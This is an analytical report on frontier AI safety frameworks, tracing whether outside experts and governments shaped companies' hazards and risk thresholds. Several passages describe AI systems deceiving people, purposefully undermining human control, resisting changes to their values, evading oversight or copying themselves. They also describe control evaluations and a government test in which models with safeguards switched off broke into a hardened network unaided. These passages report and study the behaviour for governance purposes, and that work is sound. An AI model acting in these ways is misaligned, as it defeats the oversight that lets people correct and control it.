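Google DeepMind named its advisers more fully than Anthropic or OpenAI did. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it thanks several independent researchers and seven organisations for their input: Apollo Research, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, the Center for the Governance of AI, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. Readers can therefore ask each organisation what it advised. The list includes a British government body but no US one, although Google is based in the United States.

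Google DeepMind does not say in the acknowledgement what any of them advised on. Footnotes connect at least two of the organisations to particular passages. The framework recommends "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would catch a model trying to undermine them, and cites a paper by researchers at Redwood Research. It also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough, and cites a template from the UK institute. Both passages concern safeguards. The citations show only that Google DeepMind had read the work, but it also thanks these organisations for input, so they probably discussed it.

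Google DeepMind's launch post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), says the company worked with experts in industry, academia and government on understanding the risks, on evaluations and on mitigations, but does not list thresholds among these areas. At the end, the post calls the Seoul Commitments an important step and says that finding the right capability thresholds "will require the input of broader society, including governments". So at the deadline for publishing thresholds defined with outside input, the company was describing broad input on thresholds as still to come. It may already have had advice on them from specialists, but it did not say so.

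Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework dropped one hazard and added another, deceptive alignment, which the company defines as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. The company explained in its post that it did not know how likely the capabilities behind this risk were to arise, but thought the field should prepare for them. The acknowledgements include Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which both specialise in this risk. Of the hazards in the three companies' frameworks, deceptive alignment therefore seems the most likely to have been added on outside advice, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Google DeepMind presents the approach as its own.

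Google DeepMind dropped autonomy, which had been a category of misuse. A footnote explains that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk. The company's threat models suggested that the remaining misuse did not require heightened deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind does not credit anyone outside the company with that conclusion.

Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reworded most of the thresholds.

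| Hazard | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, substantially raising their ability to cause mass casualties | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, or drastically cuts the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
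| Faster AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

This is calibration, so commitment II applies. One argument for the new wording is that it ties the CBRN and cyber thresholds to expected harm, which is closer to what society cares about than a model's abilities are. It also extends the CBRN threshold to better-resourced attackers. But it drops the factor of ten and the doubling, and the framework doesn't quantify "severe scale". Two observers with the same test results could now disagree more easily about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The UK government's 2023 advice had asked for thresholds that would prevent such disagreement.

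In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the launch post for version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe the new definitions as sharper and more focused on critical threats. They say the update as a whole builds on collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government. They name none of these experts, and the framework itself no longer has an acknowledgements section.

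Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2026, still gives less information about who advised the company than the 2025 deadline version did. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind identifies risks using its own taxonomies and expertise and "relevant external research". It involves outside experts "as needed" when assessing a model that nears a threshold, and "may engage" outside parties, including governments, on development and deployment. It reviews the framework at least once a year, using information from industry forums and other sources, and may then change the framework's hazards and thresholds.

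The 2026 version also introduced a lower kind of threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe, to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind moved its first threshold for deceptive alignment into this lower tier and removed the second, higher one. Version 3.0 had called its misalignment thresholds "illustrative only" and attached no rules to them, whereas a model that reaches the 2026 threshold must undergo regular risk assessments, including of how staff use it inside the company. Again, the company credits no outside party for these changes.

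### Does the Frontier Model Forum count as outside input?

Anthropic and OpenAI both name the Frontier Model Forum among their sources, and Google DeepMind refers to industry forums. Four developers, including these three, founded the forum in 2023 to share safety practices and research. In June 2025 the forum published a technical report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, which covers the choice of hazards and the level at which each should trigger action. Three months later Google DeepMind cited the forum's technical reports among the work that informed version 3.0.

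Input from competitors can be valuable because a rival may have found a danger in its own model first, and commercial secrecy leaves it few other ways to share the details. Competitors also have little reason to flatter one another, and one that has accepted a strict threshold will want the others to accept it too.

But the advice can be circular. In the same footnote, Google DeepMind cites the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the forum bases much of its guidance on what its members already do. When OpenAI consults the forum, some of what it hears comes from Google and Anthropic, which have been reading OpenAI's publications. Someone counting sources could mistake a single industry view for several independent ones. The forum is also unlikely to recommend tracking a hazard if all its members would find that burdensome.

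The forum's advice can therefore improve a threshold, but on its own it should not satisfy commitment II. Discounting the forum makes little difference to Anthropic's version 2.0 or OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because both list other kinds of adviser. It matters more for Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Apart from published research, industry forums are the only outside source the company says it draws on when it reviews its hazards and thresholds.

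METR is more plausibly an independent influence on all three companies than the forum is. Anthropic and OpenAI both credit it with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, and Google DeepMind thanks it by name. However, that influence is on the overall design of the frameworks, and is little evidence of input into any particular hazard or threshold.

### One hazard, three decisions

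The three companies have made different decisions about models that are very good at changing what people believe and do, a danger they call persuasion or manipulation. In October 2024 Anthropic left this danger out because it believed the capability was not yet well enough understood, though it recognised the potential risk and was "actively consulting experts". Version 3.4 still has no threshold for it.

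OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria for inclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes that explanation and rejects it. He accepts that persuasion partly calls for a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He points to OpenAI's earlier definition of the "critical" level, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model would surely be dangerous enough to meet the severity criterion. The more plausible objections are that persuasion is hard to measure and that its harms build up slowly, but in the explanation he quotes, OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails.

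Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Flynn and colleagues say that the addition builds on the company's own research. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study of how to measure the danger. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions, and then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. The company still labels the threshold exploratory.

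OpenAI has also brought back harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but only as an exploratory category with no defined tiers. It argues that monitoring a model after deployment may address this risk better than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind, in its experiments, assumes that testing can give a developer useful information. Independent psychologists or specialists in election interference could help settle this disagreement, but if either company has consulted them, it has not published their answers. Only Anthropic mentions consulting experts on whether to include manipulation, and it does not say whether they agreed with leaving it out.

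The law is the most likely outside reason that OpenAI began listing manipulation again. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess risks including harmful manipulation, CBRN threats, cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI's document covers the same four hazards, and the company wrote it partly to comply with the code. The code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added manipulation two months after the code appeared and used the EU's term "systemic risk" in one passage of version 3.0. The company's earlier research explains the addition equally well. If the code was the cause, regulators added a hazard to a developer's list by requiring it, which is a stronger influence than the advice that the Seoul Commitments call for.

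## What the other signatories reported, and who published nothing

Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and Magic have also published frameworks. Together with Microsoft, Meta and G42, they make up the rest of the twelve that METR counted. Amazon, Cohere and xAI have each named outside organisations that helped them. Of the three, only xAI said what the help was for, and the newest version of its framework no longer names the organisations. Eight other signatories had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025.

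### Amazon, Naver, Nvidia and Magic

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, thanks METR "for feedback during the development of this Framework". The timing fits commitment II, because METR commented before Amazon published its thresholds. But Amazon does not say whether METR commented on any of the thresholds, which cover CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research.

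Amazon also promises to work with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds "account for evolving (and potentially new) threats". This work could lead Amazon to recalibrate its thresholds or even add new hazards. Nine months later, Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answered a question about outside expertise by repeating this promise almost word for word, without mentioning any threshold that had changed. The report does name two organisations that tested Amazon's Nova Premier model, Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons and METR for automated research, but those tests belong under commitment I.

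Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) came out four weeks after the Seoul summit and covered two hazards, loss of control (AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species") and misuse (for example, to develop biochemical weapons). Naver planned to assess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The sixfold figure determines when Naver runs a test, not when a risk becomes intolerable, and Naver doesn't credit anyone outside the company with it. Naver names Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science & Technology as research partners, and says that work with academia and others produced Korean-language datasets and benchmarks.

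Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, replaced both hazards with a grid that crosses three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three aims (protecting life and physical safety, protecting economic value, and preventing unjust discrimination). Naver says it based the grid on the misuse risks from the first version. The grid no longer includes loss of control, although Naver is now introducing agents that act on a user's behalf.

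Naver attributes the overhaul to the spread of AI through its services, its growing use of several models together, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. A Naver team leader quoted by Edaily, a Korean news outlet, also pointed to global trends in AI ethics and domestic policy. The company says it takes advice from independent experts on evaluations and "key decision-making processes", but it does not name them. It names several institutions, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute, as general collaborators, but does not link any of them to the new list of risks.

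Nvidia's document is unusual because the company said it was not developing any frontier models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia would assess one. It lists four hazards: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. The list came from Nvidia's own risk analysis and was then checked against published research. "Stakeholder consultation" was one source for a broader repository of hazards, but the paper does not identify the stakeholders. It also says that the repository suits models with a known use, and that frontier models require additional thought about speculative risks.

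Nvidia scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and a measure of how hard it is to detect and predict. Simkin and colleagues present this scale as Nvidia's own work. The scale would have benefited from an outside check, because their sample analysis gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the published values can produce.

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, with no sign of an update by December 2025. The policy's threshold for help with pandemic agents is the kind that commitment II covers. The index doesn't show who advised Magic on the policy, so an assessor would need to answer the five questions from the policy itself before grading the company.

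### Cohere's missing hazards

*Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), from the Canadian company Cohere, thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing it and giving feedback. It does not say what they advised or what changed as a result.

Cohere sells language models to businesses, and most of the harms it discusses could arise in a workplace. They include a summary of job applications that disadvantages one group, insecure code, malware and child sexual abuse material. Cohere acknowledges that other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as those from radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, but it chooses not to do the same. It argues that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

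Its main example is biological weapons. According to Cohere, existing research looks at whether a model gives people access to information, but neglects the other steps towards an attack and does not systematically compare models with other tools, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

The criticism has some force, because a model that recites a dangerous fact any search engine also provides may have added little. But a weak study leaves the size of a danger uncertain, so it does not show that the danger is small. Google DeepMind faced similar uncertainty over manipulation and set a threshold it labelled exploratory. Waiting until a catastrophic harm is observable also defeats much of the purpose of a threshold, which is to prompt action beforehand.

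Cohere does not credit any outsider with the decision to leave these hazards out. It had already drafted the framework when the two organisations reviewed it, so it had probably settled on its approach, though they could have urged it to reconsider. Both are better known for work on technology's effects on rights and society than for work on weapons, and Cohere thanks no specialist in nuclear security or autonomous AI. It links to a research paper to support its argument about biological risk, but that does not amount to taking outside advice. The reviewers may have agreed with the omission or objected to it, and either organisation could clarify this by publishing its comments.

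Cohere also gave its reviewers little to calibrate. An adviser on thresholds would normally help decide where the limit should lie, but Cohere's "bright line" for an acceptable model is that tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. A new model that refuses harmful requests as reliably as the last one could pass, even if it would be far more useful to someone who got around the refusals.

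### xAI's capability thresholds

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, listed six tests of knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons or cyberattacks, with an example threshold for each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models scored 35.4%. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the example was 30%, when the leading model scored 35%.

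xAI gave these numbers only as examples, in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)", and said it would set the real thresholds in a later version. It called safeguards adequate only if a model's scores stayed within the thresholds, so it may have meant for refusals to lower the scores. It also reserved the option to release a model that exceeded a threshold if the benefits outweighed the risks.

Publishing provisional numbers is a sensible way to seek input, because critics can argue for 10% or 25% before the numbers are final. xAI invited researchers to contribute better tests but named no outside adviser on the draft.

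xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in August, about three months later than planned. The company kept nearly all the tests but no longer attached a threshold to any of them. Instead, it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Seoul Commitments allow a threshold based on safeguards. But this one measures how often a model declines to help, and a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would pass if it almost always refused. The threshold therefore gives no warning that the model has become more dangerous to anyone who defeats its safeguards.

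xAI made a similar cut to its measures for loss of control. In the draft it had proposed limits on how often a model lies under pressure, how far it values power and its own spread, and how strongly it resists changes to its values. The August version kept only the limit on lying, at the draft's example figure of 50%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the honesty test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI used the same test and figure in its next version.

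The company credits no outsider with the example thresholds, with the decision to drop them or with the 1-in-20 figure. It does credit outsiders with two closely related pieces of work:

- Experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) helped to identify critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. xAI's filters block detailed help with those steps.
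- SecureBio also helped to develop the set of harmless and restricted questions on which xAI measures the 1-in-20 threshold.

The work on critical steps is threat modelling, which shaped the safeguards. Developing the questions is calibration, because it affects how xAI measures a threshold. A model can easily stay below 1 in 20 if the restricted questions are blatant requests for a weapon, but much less easily if they resemble ordinary laboratory queries. SecureBio may therefore have influenced how strict the threshold is without choosing the number. xAI lists the critical steps, from planning an attack to particular laboratory methods, so readers can see what the collaboration produced, though not what each adviser recommended.

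xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote in December to comply with California's law, kept the named experts and both thresholds. But it changed the scale of harm on which xAI particularly focuses. Previously this was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The new version uses the law's definition, which cuts the first figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. California's legislators thus lowered the human toll that xAI uses to define a catastrophe, whereas its named advisers are not on record as having moved any number.

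By June 2026, xAI had removed both the named experts and the numerical thresholds. Earlier versions said that xAI worked with government bodies, non-governmental organisations, testing firms, other companies and academics to identify the critical steps. The equivalent sentence in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says only that "xAI works to identify" them. The framework includes expert interviews and panels in a long list of methods for gathering information about a risk. It refers to risk tiers and thresholds but gives no figures for them.

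The June version of xAI's framework, which dropped the numbers, also added harmful manipulation to the hazard list. Its footnotes cite the EU's code of practice for both the term and the analysis that produced xAI's four main hazards. Google DeepMind made the same addition, but one can only infer from timing and wording that the code encouraged it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts xAI among five companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but notes that such frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

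### The six frameworks side by side

| Framework | Outside input? | Source | Step it reached | Advice or resulting change reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Yes | METR | Not stated | No |
| Naver, June 2024 | Yes, as research partnerships | Two universities named | Datasets and tests | No |
| Naver, July 2026 | In general terms | Unnamed experts; institutions named only as collaborators | Evaluations and "key" decisions | No |
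| Nvidia, August 2025 | Yes | Unnamed stakeholders | General repository of hazards | No |
| Magic | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Cohere, February 2025 | Yes | Centre for Democracy and Technology, Ada Lovelace Institute | Not stated | No |
| xAI, draft, February 2025 | Not reported | None named | None | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | SecureBio, NIST, RAND, EBRC | Threat modelling; measurement of one threshold | In part: lists the critical steps |
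| xAI, June 2026 | In general terms | None named | Assessment of risk | No |

### Why METR does not count IBM and Samsung

IBM and Samsung have each published a document about AI safety, but METR lists neither as a framework. According to METR, IBM has described how it already governs its AI but has not published a framework for severe risks. Commitment II requires companies to state when a severe risk would become intolerable. A description of governance can explain how a company approves and oversees its AI products without setting that threshold.

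Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR sets this document apart without saying why, but the reason may be its scope. On-device models run on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre, so they have to be fairly small, whereas the Seoul Commitments concern the most advanced models.

Nvidia also said that it was not developing a frontier model, but it still published an assessment of the hazards one might pose. This weakens a possible defense of both companies, that a developer without a frontier model has no severe risks to manage.

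METR's dividing line is reasonable but not sharp. Its index includes Cohere, which declined to set thresholds for catastrophic risks, and Naver, whose 2024 framework covered loss of control and biochemical weapons. If Naver had published only its 2026 version, organised around consumer services, METR might have grouped it with Samsung. An entry in the index therefore shows that a developer has published a relevant document, but not that the document contains a usable threshold. METR warns that indexing a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and the warning is useful because METR also advised Amazon on one of the documents.

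### The six signatories with no framework

In December 2025, METR listed six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR had listed the same six in March, a month after the deadline. 01.ai and MiniMax signed three days before the Paris summit, so it is understandable that they missed the deadline itself. The other four had signed in May 2024.

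The six include every Chinese signatory. The March index referred readers to a Carnegie Endowment article about similar safety commitments that AI companies made within China. Those commitments may show that Chinese developers accept the same general aims, but they do not replace the missing frameworks promised under the Seoul commitments.

The six had published no framework by December 2025, but it is unclear whether any of them did so in the following year. A June 2026 copy of METR's comparison still put the number of published policies at twelve, although METR had evidently not updated the page, since it also listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced four months earlier. None of the six is among the five companies that the Future of Life Institute credited with fuller frameworks in July, but its list was not a full survey of the Seoul signatories.

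European law gives some of these companies a reason to write a framework. Mistral AI is based in France, and OpenAI and xAI have revised their documents with the EU's code of practice in mind. An assessor should check each company's website for a recent framework and ask whether the company has prepared one for regulators. A confidential document could be good evidence that a company manages its risks, but the company would still not have met its Seoul commitment to publish.

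If a signatory has not published a framework, readers cannot tell whether it has risk thresholds or whether outsiders helped set them. Mistral AI, for example, might have consulted the French government at length, and Zhipu AI might have strict internal limits that Chinese biologists helped to set. The right entry for such a company is therefore "no framework" rather than "not reported".

The two entries also describe different failings. Signatories only "should" take input, but they undertook more firmly to publish a framework by a fixed deadline. A signatory that missed the deadline broke that promise whether or not it took advice.

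## What governments contributed

Governments tested the signatories' models, brought companies together to discuss draft frameworks and eventually passed laws about such frameworks. There is no public evidence that any government advised a signatory on where to set a particular threshold. At Seoul, governments also planned to develop their own thresholds, which would have given every signatory official advice to draw on, but they do not appear to have produced any joint ones.

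### What the ministers promised

On 22 May 2024, the day after the developers' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They set no firm deadline, stating only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

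In its press release that day, the UK government made the plan sound firmer, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers could have fulfilled their plan with a set of proposals. They did not call the thresholds shared or commit to agreeing on any.

The ministers' thresholds would have marked a different point from the developers'. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, explained that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Under commitment II, a developer decides when a severe risk becomes intolerable, but someone must first decide which risks are severe. If governments had decided that, developers would have had less freedom to choose which hazards their thresholds covered. For example, if ministers had agreed that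 any model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen poses a severe risk, a developer with no biological threshold would have had to explain the omission.

The ministers gave two examples of severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Their examples did not include cyberattacks, although OpenAI was already tracking that risk. The ministers included manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI later added it as a danger to the people being manipulated.

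OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered both of the ministers' examples in some form, under CBRN threats and model autonomy. The statement may have encouraged newer signatories to track these hazards, but it gave the most experienced developers little new. It also didn't help them decide where to set their thresholds, because ministers did not say how much assistance counts as meaningful.

### What governments had produced by the Paris summit, and since

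The closest thing to preparatory work was an expert survey and public consultation that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, helped run between August and October 2024. Schuett and colleagues published the findings in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit and fifteen months after the ministers met. They asked how to set thresholds in general and did not propose one for any hazard. Participants mostly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that government authorities should be able to enforce them, but they did not agree on how to justify a specific threshold. Schuett and colleagues found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

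On 7 February 2025, just before the leaders met in Paris, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held the panel on thresholds whose participants warned about groupthink. The notice for the event, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, linked it to the ministers' ambition. The panel included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and the EU's AI Office.

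The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives an example of a government threshold from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Panellists doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have produced little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers finished with open questions about how to measure thresholds, build consensus on them and respond when a model crosses one.

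The main summit gave thresholds even less attention. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, reports that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks by that date. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. That is an exaggeration, given the panel, but the panel was a poor substitute for asking companies in front of heads of government whether they had kept their promises. The participants' official statement, from the AI Action Summit (2025), opens with the public interest, digital divides and sustainable development.

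Government attention to thresholds has not recovered much since. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 omits them. The UK now plans to make human control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the government has proposed a Manchester Compact covering people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Governments could add thresholds to that list, since independent checks would be easier with an agreed standard.

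Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs the support of the United States and China. Fourteen of the 20 Seoul signatories are based in those two countries. China did not join the ministers' statement in 2024, and the United States did not sign the declaration of November 2026.

### American agreements to test models

There were no joint thresholds to consult, so a signatory that wanted a government's advice had to get it directly. In the United States, the main channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

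On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before and after release and carries out related research. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that officials can see what the model itself can do. Staff from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a task force of national security specialists. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

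NIST does not mention thresholds in the announcement. The government tests models and receives information, and the developer can use the results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold that the developer set. Commitment I covers this work. Feedback is meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which might mean stronger safeguards. Officials could also tell a developer that its threshold is too high, but neither side has announced that this has happened.

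Microsoft signed its agreement fifteen months after the deadline for publishing frameworks, so advice given under it could influence only later versions. NIST calls the three agreements "expanded" collaborations, which suggests some earlier contact, but it does not describe that contact.

The best-documented American contribution came before these agreements, when NIST helped xAI with threat modelling for chemical and biological weapons, which is one step removed from setting a threshold. By June 2026, a month after signing an agreement with CAISI, xAI had removed NIST's name from its framework. The company may have been working more closely with the government than before while disclosing less about it.

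Secrecy may hide other contributions. The May agreements allow testing in classified environments. This matters most for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI says it cannot fully study the danger without access to classified knowledge. If officials told a developer that its nuclear threshold rested on a mistaken idea of what is hard about building a bomb, they could not publish the correction. The developer could still report that it received classified advice on the threshold and say whether it changed anything as a result.

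CAISI also has aims other than safety. NIST expects the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An agency that wants American companies to stay ahead may hesitate to recommend a threshold that would hold one of them back. Developers therefore have good reason to consult someone else as well, though CAISI can still be a trusted actor and its access to secret information makes it hard to replace.

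### A conference on draft frameworks

The UK government gave signatories their clearest opportunity to take advice before the deadline. On 21 and 22 November 2024, its AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) held a conference near San Francisco with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. About 100 invited participants from signatory companies and research bodies were due to attend. AISI's call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, invited signatories to present current or draft frameworks "to solicit feedback and discussion". The UK government also encouraged participants to submit ideas for setting risk thresholds.

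The organisers devoted one topic to commitment II. They asked how developers defined their thresholds, how anyone could check that they were adequate, whether they should depend on capabilities alone, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" Under another topic, they asked what chances outsiders had to contribute to frameworks. They also asked what help was needed by companies that had not yet written one.

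A signatory that brought a draft threshold to this meeting, listened to criticism and then reconsidered would have done what commitment II describes. The Paris summit was still eleven weeks away, which left enough time to change a number or a definition. But a company could also attend, talk about security and leave its thresholds alone. The invitation to seek feedback does not show that anyone gave it. The organisers planned to publish most of the companies' submissions, but these would not necessarily show what the companies learned.

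Google DeepMind is the company most likely to have benefited from the conference. In its February 2025 framework, published just over ten weeks later, it thanks both organisers (the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI) for their input. They may equally have given that input in private, and the acknowledgement does not connect either of them to a threshold, so the company or one of the organisers would have to confirm what happened.

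In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark mentioned to Parliament the UK institute's later discussions of frameworks with the major developers. These discussions could include advice on thresholds, and they are the British channel closest to commitment II. Clark did not say which companies or which parts of their frameworks the institute had discussed.

### The British test of OpenAI's "Critical" models

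The UK institute, AISI, is better known for testing. It said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. One recent test bears directly on a threshold and shows how much a government can contribute without helping to define the threshold itself.

OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber operations is "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at this level. OpenAI concluded from further evaluations, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, that Astra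 had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

On 1 December the UK institute published its results for that model, GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find and exploit a route into a properly secured network by itself. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security, when building its harder networks.

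Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said that these results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold. The results bear mainly on the second route to that threshold, because the target was hardened and the models found their own way in. They are weaker evidence on the first route, which concerns many real systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated system. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. There were also no active defenders, and a defended network might have been harder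 to break into.

The UK government did not help to define this threshold, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI had written the definition and given GPT-6 Astra its rating three months before the institute published. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, so OpenAI may have seen the results before it confirmed the rating. In that case, the institute would have helped to rate the model under a definition OpenAI had already written.

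An outside test is still valuable. A company judging its own models might give a low rating to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards, or a high one to advertise its product. An institute that doesn't sell models has neither motive. The test could also lead to input on thresholds later. "Critical" is the top of OpenAI's scale, so these models and still more dangerous ones would get the same rating. If OpenAI adds a level or redefines this one, the officials who watched the models break into Zero Energy would be well placed to advise on where to set the threshold.

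### Who counts as a home government

None of the British work counts as advice from a home government except, arguably, any advice to Google DeepMind, which is based in London and writes its own framework.

This matters less than it may seem, because the UK institute can easily qualify as another kind of trusted actor. A developer that took the institute's advice on a threshold could still be asked why it had not consulted its own government, but it might have a good answer, such as the institute's greater expertise on the hazard.

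The definition depends on the country where a company is headquartered, so it also excludes some authorities with power over the signatories. It excludes California, where several signatories are based, because California is a state. It excludes the European Commission because the EU is not a country, so Mistral AI's home government is the French government.

The six home governments have joined international work on the subject to different degrees. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) lists the first members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in the same week as the conference on frameworks.

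| Home government | Seoul signatories | Joined the ministers' statement | Founding member of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| China | 3 | No | No |
| South Korea | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | Yes | No |
| Canada | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1 | Yes | Yes |

**South Korea** co-hosted the Seoul summit and has an AI safety institute, which Naver lists as a general collaborator. Neither Naver nor the institute has described any advice on thresholds. The government's clearest influence is through its AI Basic Act, which Naver gave as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2026. The rewrite removed loss of control from the hazard list, although ministers in Seoul, including South Korea's, had named evasion of human oversight as a severe risk. Naver does not say that the government asked for the removal or knew of it beforehand. Samsung has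 no such framework in which to report advice.

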